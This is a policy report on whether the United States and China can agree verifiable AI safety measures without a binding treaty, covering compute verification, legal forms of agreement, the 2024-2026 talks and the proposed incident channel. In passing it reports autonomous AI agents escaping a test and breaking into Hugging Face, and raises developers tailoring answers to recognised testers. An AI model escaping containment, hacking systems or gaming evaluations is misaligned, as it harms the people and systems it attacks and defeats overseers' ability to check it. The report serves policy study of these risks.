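# Whether states can agree verifiable AI safety measures without a binding treaty

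## What a verifiable measure is, and what agreeing without a treaty means

Governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence can promise one another to take precautions. They can do so in a *binding treaty*, an agreement that they intend international law to govern, whatever its title, or in a *political commitment*, a promise that neither side intends to be legally binding. Either way, each government will want to know whether the other is keeping its word. This matters most between the United States and China, which make the most capable current general-purpose models, known as *frontier AI*.

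The United States and China might each promise that none of their developers will release a model above a given size before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar promise. What would each government need to see to believe that the other was keeping its promise?

### What a rival would have to see

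What states can verify depends on how developers make a model. In *training*, a developer feeds a network enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the *weights*, until the outputs improve. Anyone who holds the weights can then *run* the model, or compute its answers to new questions. Both require *compute*, which is computing work measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). At the frontier, both use thousands of specialised AI chips in data centres.

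People who propose rules about a model's size usually mean the compute used to train it, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Five thousand of them running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) perform 5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

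Baker and colleagues call AI work "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They exclude smaller jobs, partly because checking those would mean intruding on ordinary computers. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, since a frontier model may be dangerous even when it is run on a smaller scale.

Chips are convenient to monitor because few firms can make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

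The rival now has a fairly definite list of things to check, some of which concern *declared use*, the computing work that a country has reported. The rival needs evidence that the reported models came from the training the country described, and that the test results are genuine. Because a developer could also test a harmless model and release a different one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls for proof that the weights and code in the test match those in use.

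The rest concerns *undeclared use*, which is work the country has not reported. The rival needs evidence that the reported jobs account for all the work done in the known data centres, so that none of them produced a secret model. It also needs evidence that there is no *hidden capacity*, meaning chips or data centres the country has not reported.

A cheat will go for whichever of these four points has the weakest guard. Suppose inspectors would catch a breach at three of them nine times in ten, but would find a hidden data centre only two times in ten. Then the chance of catching a determined violator is two in ten, the minimum of the four and not their average. (Baker and colleagues note an exception: a violator might add up small breaches at several points.)

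Testing a developer's public product provides only limited verification. It misses any model the developer uses only in-house, and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and tailor the answers they receive.

Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the American and Soviet ban on a class of missiles, could tell one missile type from another by its neutron signature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can confirm such physical measurements independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harm before it happens. The nearest substitute is an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

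### Checking a promise and punishing a breach

*Verification* is the process by which one party gains evidence that another is doing what it promised. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines *monitoring* as the means of obtaining the information, and verification as the whole process that ends in a judgement about compliance. For example, metering a data centre's power use is monitoring, while verification also includes an official's decision about whether the readings fit the declared training run.

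*Enforcement* is what others do to a party that has broken its promise, and it is often left to someone other than whoever checks for violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and leaves the response to them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same distinction for tracking exported chips, where the checks can reveal a violation but someone then has to investigate and act.

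The two still depend on each other. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) held that verification deters cheating only if the consequences are clear and assured. UNIDIR and VERTIC add that serious violations must be detected early enough for the other parties to respond. They do not require detection to be certain, because the risk of being caught may deter a government even from a breach that inspectors would probably miss.

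A *confidence-building measure* is a more modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, meant to reduce suspicion and misreading rather than to limit anyone's capabilities.

### What governments can promise

A government can promise to talk or notify, to follow a procedure, or to stay under a limit. A rival needs quite different evidence to verify each one.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold the *US-China AI Dialogue*, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and to set up an *incident channel* for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must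 be before one country tells the other. He gave an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely example. The channel is a promise to notify, and neither country can directly check that the other is reporting every incident. It would learn that the promise had been broken when news of an unreported incident reached it some other way.

A promise to run the biological-weapons test is a promise to follow a procedure, as is a promise to filter dangerous requests or to repeat an evaluation each time training compute grows by a set amount. To verify that the test was run, the rival needs some access to the model or a report it has reason to trust. It also needs assurance that every model was tested.

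A limit might ban any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or halt further work on a model that has failed its evaluation. A compute cap requires less knowledge of what is inside a model than a testing rule does. But the count of compute has to be complete, because a state could use one large unreported data centre to exceed the cap undetected.

Baker and colleagues think such differences are smaller than they look, because checking most rules comes down to establishing which models, data and code the large clusters of chips worked on. That seems right for procedures and limits, but it fits notification less well, where inspectors must establish whether an event happened and who did not report it. They treat as a separate problem that a country can comply fully with a badly chosen rule without reducing the danger.

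### Binding, and "no treaty" in the American sense

An agreement is binding under international law when the states that make it intend it to be. The US State Department's rule, in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), requires the parties to intend their undertaking to be legally binding and governed by international law. The rule gives the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on borders, human rights and military confidence-building, as an example of a text with only political or moral weight.

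Drafters show through their wording whether they intend a text to be binding. The United States told the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, that it keeps "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. It therefore objects to the common phrase "non-binding agreement" and prefers "instrument" or "arrangement". Leaving out a provision on which law governs a text is risky, because the United States then presumes that international law does, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress.

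Mulligan also distinguishes two meanings of "treaty" that American debate often confuses. In international law, the word covers any binding agreement between states, but in American usage it covers only those that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote. Presidents also conclude *executive agreements*, which bind the United States internationally without that vote. The authority for one can come from ordinary legislation, an earlier treaty, or the President's constitutional powers alone. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements.

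The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons for five years, was an executive agreement that Congress approved by statute. Two governments could therefore conclude an AI agreement that is not a treaty in the American sense and still be fully bound by law.

The 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act generally bars the US executive from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or legislation. The Senate has also declared, in approving several arms treaties, that it will consider such limits only as treaties. It is far from clear whether a cap on training commercial AI models would count as a limit on armaments.

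A political commitment is much easier for a President to make because it needs no approval from Congress. Since 2023 the executive has had to send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy and, with some exceptions, publish it. But this duty applies only once the instrument is complete, and it does not cover instruments that rest on defence or intelligence authorities. The ease of making political commitments is their main attraction, and also the reason members of Congress have complained about them for decades.

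Making a deal between the United States and China legally binding would not by itself provide a way to enforce it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks an arms agreement, but both countries are permanent members and can veto them.

### Legal force and verification are separate choices

Nor does legal force settle whether anyone can check. Governments have tried all four combinations.

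| | Other parties can check | No system for checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): short-notice inspections, with no right of refusal | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): no inspectorate; complaints go to consultation or the Security Council |
| **Not binding** | Stockholm Document (1986): European and North American states may request inspections of one another's military exercises | UN Register of Conventional Arms (1991): states volunteer figures on arms imports and exports, and nobody verifies them |

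UNIDIR and VERTIC reserve the word "verification" for checks on legal obligations, so they would not strictly apply it to the Stockholm inspections, though they concede that mandatory inspections made the distinction less clear. The UN panel uses the word more broadly, to cover obligations under "treaties, agreements or arrangements". The broader use suits AI better, because an inspector who counts tanks or chips learns the same thing whether or not the agreement is legally binding.

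Still, the bottom-left cell offers only limited evidence that states can agree verifiable measures without a treaty. The UN panel observes that most arms control regimes have had formal, legally binding verification, so the Stockholm Document is the less common case. It also dealt with notice and observation of military exercises, while the cuts in European forces came later, under a binding 1990 treaty.

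The United States told the International Law Commission that immunities for people working on another state's territory generally need a binding text. States that make a political commitment to let foreign inspectors into data centres might therefore also need a small binding agreement on the inspectors' immunity.

### Where the positions part

One camp holds that governments should start now with measures that need no treaty, check what they can, and build from there. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) come close to this view in *Before the first AI crisis*, where they urge Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. A second camp holds that only a binding treaty with inspections and penalties is enough when the danger is a catastrophe and the temptation to race is strong. A third would protect an American lead instead of relying on any agreement with a rival. Even Scher and Thiergart, who design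 ways to check compliance with agreements, allow that strong export controls and very strong security around model weights might make cooperation unnecessary in the short term.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The camps dispute whether outsiders can check what a declared data centre is computing, whether they can find hidden capacity, and whether anyone can test that a model is safe. They also dispute whether governments keep promises that have no legal force, and whether such measures would lower the risk of catastrophe or only appear to.

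The answers may favour different camps. Someone who thinks hidden data centres are impossible to find has a reason to distrust any compute cap, binding or not, but can still want the incident channel.

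## What governments have agreed on AI since 2024

The incident channel is the most concrete item in a short record. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their leaders discussed it at at least four summits between November 2024 and November 2026. These meetings produced nothing stronger than political commitments. None of those commitments limits what developers may build or lets either country inspect anything in the other.

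### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's delegation included officials from its technology ministries but was led by a diplomat, Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's North American department. The Americans raised the risks of AI and what they called China's misuse of it, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

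Each government then published its own account of the meeting. They issued no joint statement and made no specific commitments, so there was nothing to verify. They did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Because both accounts include this point, neither government can easily deny it later. But the statement did not commit either military to change anything, and it gave neither side a way to inspect the other's nuclear command systems, which are among the most secret systems a state has.

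### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue about it (South China Morning Post, 2026). Some outlets reported after the visit that the two leaders had signed an AI safety pact, but the governments did not confirm one.

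The White House published the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The agency summary in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* covers new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, farm goods, Iran and North Korea, but has no item on AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it.

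The only result in May was a promise to talk, which Beijing announced without giving a date. Anyone could check that promise by seeing whether the talks happened, and they took place four months later.

### The September talks and the two official texts

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in two months. He said the US had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work.

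The AI talks between China and the United States were part of a trade negotiation. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. AI is now handled by two senior officials who meet often and have their leaders' attention, which was not the case in Geneva. But AI safety also shares an agenda with tariffs and soybeans, so a dispute over another issue could stall progress on it.

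Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of outcomes instead of a joint text. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

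| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next round** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
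| **Name of the technology** | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | No such item |

The two lists are very close in substance, which is some evidence that the officials had worked out the wording together. They differ in the last row, on whether the two governments had agreed on a name for the subject. The White House presented the new term as accepted by both leaders, but the Chinese ministry did not mention it and wrote "AI" throughout. Washington probably means AI in general by "SI", since Trump's officials use the term that way. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so on a literal reading an "SI incident" might be something that has not happened yet.

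Nothing in either list suggests that the governments meant to create legal obligations. The White House used the word "agreed", which American treaty lawyers reserve for binding texts, but its fact sheet is a report of a meeting, not an instrument between states.

Neither government can check that the other reports every incident, but each will know whether the Dialogue meets and could send a test message to see whether anyone answers the line.

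The Chinese ministry also reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel but, like it, was still a plan for a later agreement in September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the smaller steps worthwhile.

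### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the Dialogue's agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither September list had included the testing item. Exchanging practices would not oblige a developer in either country to run a test or show anyone the result. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

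On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested the talks were less advanced. Asked after a G7 meeting whether there had been serious talks on AI guardrails since September, he said the two sides had spoken at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives, and that it was "still a work in progress". He had nothing to announce, IANS reported.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. It does not report that Trump accepted this position, and it does not mention military decisions, the Dialogue or the incident channel. According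 to the account, the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their overall relationship.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bloomberg noted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Washington had not published any account of its own by 20 November.

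Even Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding is imprecise. In the interview, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then of AI not being autonomous for "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" being launched without a human. An air-defence system that selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but might well comply with the other two. The understanding covers much more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is much less well documented. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, whereas only one American official, speaking on television, has described this one.

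At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". This position is compatible with an understanding about military commanders, which would put no rule on AI companies. It is much harder to reconcile with the measures a rival could verify, such as required tests or a cap on training compute, because those would regulate the companies directly.

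Both governments continued their dispute over chips despite the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

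### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash.

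Officials have described the scope differently. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's text refers only to "AI incidents".

These wordings would cover different events. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If they had broken into a Chinese retailer's website instead, Bessent's November wording would have called for an alert, because it would have been a serious incident involving an American model. Under the September wording, American officials could reasonably have argued that the break-in did not threaten national security and that they did not have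 to report it.

The case is harder when a criminal gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack American hospitals. The Chinese government may know nothing about the attack until the US government tells it. If each government must report only what its own developers' systems do, someone has to decide whether a freely downloadable model still counts as the developer's.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements also did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier negotiated the channel, but the people who would understand a live intrusion work in cyber agencies, militaries and AI companies. Earlier communication lines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and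 Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thought it would need designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and procedures for emergency communication. The governments have published none of these. They also have not explained whether the country receiving an alert may ask questions, whether the sender must share technical records, or whether anyone has to shut the system down. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies noted that the private sector was also missing, although a company would often be the first to know of a problem.

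It is also unclear whether the line works yet. In his 10 November speech, Bessent still listed it among the things the two sides expected to do, and neither government appears to have announced since that it is open.

The same doubt applies to the November round of the Dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November and said that preparations were running through the trade mechanism and that the two teams were still settling the agenda and participants. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, gave only the month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the round took place. It may have taken place without an announcement or been postponed to the Miami summit. If it was postponed, the two governments missed the only dated promise in the September texts, which was also the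 easiest to check.

### What each government says it wants

The US government wants to avoid AI accidents, but staying ahead is its higher priority. When Trump accepted the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Rubio said on 10 November that the United States would judge its positions on AI by whether they benefited Americans, and that this would often bring it into conflict with China.

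On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying AI models through "malicious campaigns" of *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

China's leaders say they want AI to stay under human control and its benefits to spread more evenly. Xi urged equitable development in a speech at an AI forum in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference there that month.

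In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in Shanghai. Chinese officials have said it would help poorer countries build and use AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. They have not presented it as a body that would carry out inspections or verify safety measures.

China objects to safety measures that would restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. This makes the verifiable measures harder to negotiate than the incident channel. China, which is behind, might see a cap on training compute or a system that tracks every advanced chip as containment, even if the United States sees it as a precaution. An alert about a runaway agent weakens neither country's position,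 which probably explains why they began with the incident channel.

### The wider record

Other governments have also issued statements without legal force. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The signatories changed from summit to summit. In Paris, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

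The most checkable promises came from companies at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the company follows it when a model is nearly ready to sell.

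In the United Nations General Assembly, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI that July. Neither resolution binds states. The one binding agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and China is not a party.

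Governments have come closest to shared technical work through the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, to learn how much differences in method changed the results. Such joint testing is useful groundwork for any agreement that relies on evaluations. But China is not a member, so the network does not give the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, a common test.

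Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a broader agreement. Blaise Metreweli, the head of its foreign intelligence service MI6, said in Doha on 5 December 2026 that the government would use the presidency to forge a global agreement on "AI for Good", the Associated Press (2026) reported. She did not say whether the agreement would be binding. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned that week that AI was in danger of developing beyond human control.

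Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that the MI6 chief said the West and China need not agree on everything, but could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and the principle that humans stay in control. She also asked developers in every country, including China, to open their models to independent testing. The US and China have already promised each other a hotline, and Bessent expects them to compare testing methods, but neither has offered to let the other's experts test its models.

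## The case for measures that need no treaty

American and Chinese officials promised in May 2026 to talk about AI, and about four months later they agreed to set up the incident channel. That is very fast for arms control, though slow by the standards of an AI company. People who want to start with political commitments think such speed is more valuable than legal force.

### Why start without legal force

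A political commitment can take effect on the day leaders announce it, because it does not have to wait for approval. This matters because AI changes so quickly. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and is sceptical of deals with Beijing, estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that AI models double in capability every four months. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that even a loose set of arrangements would take at least one to two years to emerge, and a treaty would probably take longer. At McGuire's rate, capability would double three to six times in one to two years. The first measures would then apply to models 8 to 64 times as capable as those officials had in mind at the start, though it is unclear exactly what a doubling of capability means.

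Political commitments are also easier to revise than treaties. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be useless next year, and under a political commitment two governments can replace the test by exchanging letters. Treaties can partly match this flexibility by putting technical details in annexes that the parties amend through a simpler procedure, which reduces the advantage of political commitments.

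The strongest argument for such measures is that governments may adopt them out of self-interest. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would make its own developers more careful because it fears for its own security, regardless of what the other does. A government acting in its own interest has little reason to cheat, so nobody has to threaten it with punishment.

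This argument covers some safety measures but not others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that testing a model before release costs a country $10 million and spares it $50 million in expected damage. The country will test whether or not its rival does. Now suppose that holding back a powerful model for six months costs a country $10 billion, and prevents $6 billion of expected damage at home and another $6 billion in the rival country. If both countries hold back, each comes out $2 billion ahead. If only one holds back, it loses $4 billion and its rival gains $6 billion. Each country therefore does better by releasing its model, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

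States acting in parallel can therefore achieve testing, containment and better security around model weights, but probably not a delay that requires sacrifice. Sheehan more or less accepts this limit. He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus, and he concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

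### How much to ask for

Supporters of non-treaty measures disagree about how ambitious the first ones should be. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American free-market think tank R Street, is among the more cautious. It favours hotlines and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments and even "verifiable metrics", because American developers might end up restraining themselves while Chinese ones did not.

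*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that government specialists meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce the risks they find. They would discuss only cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither country would give anything up in return for the other's actions. The proposal follows the example of the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, where the two presidents negotiated when and where to announce the policy and each had his own reasons for keeping it. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave chip export controls and China's access to American models off the agenda, and would not press China to restrict its freely downloadable models. They accept that red lines and limits on model releases might eventually follow, after the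 exchange has restored some trust.

Sheehan wants much the same exchange but expects more from it. A government that knows nothing about its rival's safety work will assume there is none and race harder. He thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if American officials do not believe Chinese assurances. Such a conversation gives evidence of competence but only weak evidence of compliance, since a well-briefed delegation could represent companies that test nothing. Still, the two governments currently have little evidence of either.

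Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, argue that governments should discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. They would also have governments discuss safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters, but not those that require access to its inner workings. They concede that China lacks the technical infrastructure that the United States has for measuring catastrophic risks, and that the value of cooperation is limited by what each side contributes. A month later, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, was more hopeful, noting that Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had found the lab's results similar to his own company's.

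Chinese experts have made similar proposals. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the views of a Tsinghua University scholar who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She preferred technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. The overlap with the American proposals suggests that the two governments could agree on such an exchange without much bargaining.

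Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, would go further. He proposes a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it exceeds what the next round of talks can achieve. It would require negotiation, because red lines are of little use unless both governments agree on them. Triolo warns that sending a senior Chinese leader would help only if both sides also brought technical experts.

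IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* describes a body that could run such a mechanism. The body's format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two sides would review incidents together.

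The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to use their September meeting to start giving safety research time to catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP. Pacing is the hardest measure to achieve through parallel action because, as with the six-month delay in the example above, each country would like the other to slow down first.

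McGuire only partly belongs in this camp. MacCarthy and Schonander present him as wanting agreements that constrain China somewhat and the United States modestly. But in his own article, written before the Beijing summit, he argued that an effective agreement was unattainable as long as China thought it could catch up and did not fear reprisal for violating it, and that nobody could verify one anyway. He wanted to tighten export controls until the American lead grew from 8 months to 18 or 24. He expected China to accept limits only after that, in return for modest limits on American models.

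McGuire still supports narrow talks on safety in the meantime, and concedes that they could build relationships and prepare for real negotiations. He thought nuclear command was probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is accurate, McGuire was too pessimistic about what they would give up.

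### Turning promises into checkable claims

The most demanding proposal comes from American, European and Chinese researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that another country can check. The researchers see verification as a way to expand what the United States and China could cooperate on.

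If a government promised to stop AI from helping criminals break into hospitals, no observation could settle whether it had kept that promise. Somebody would first have to specify which models the promise covers, which test a developer must run on them, when, and what result is acceptable. The goal might then become a claim such as "Before releasing this model, the developer ran these 100 hacking tasks on it, and the model completed no more than five." An outsider could check whether that claim is true, but it could be true even if AI still helped criminals break into hospitals. The test might omit the technique that the criminals use, or the criminals might use a smaller model that the promise does not cover.

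Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, and other work supplies examples of each.

*Oversight-based verification* relies on people who have access to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a whole company, including the models it uses only in-house, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. The auditors would assign one of several "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate what they can and cannot conclude from an audit of that depth. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For rival states, the difficulty is finding an auditor whom both governments trust.

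*Proof-based verification* uses mathematics to reduce the need for trust. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm, without seeing the data, that the right program ran on the right data and gave a valid result. Dong, of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and adds that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

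Infrastructure-based verification uses evidence from chips and data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware that would let others check what a developer has done without relying on the developer's own reports. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

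The three approaches make up for one another's limits. An auditor can judge the quality of a test, which a cryptographic proof cannot. The proof can show that the test ran, and monitored hardware can help show that the developer was not training a second, secret model in the same building.

Shih and colleagues concede that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussion with public authorities and industry. Their proposal is therefore a programme of work, which the two governments could not sign as an agreement at their next summit.

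### One test, from exchange to verified result

Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks shows what each step up the scale would add.

The two governments could begin by sharing methods. Under Knight and Singer's proposal, they could discuss how to organise a *red team*, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, and how to test models that write code or browse the internet on their own, without revealing their specific tactics. Containment might be a good first topic, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Neither side has to believe the other at this stage, because each can check for itself whether a method works.

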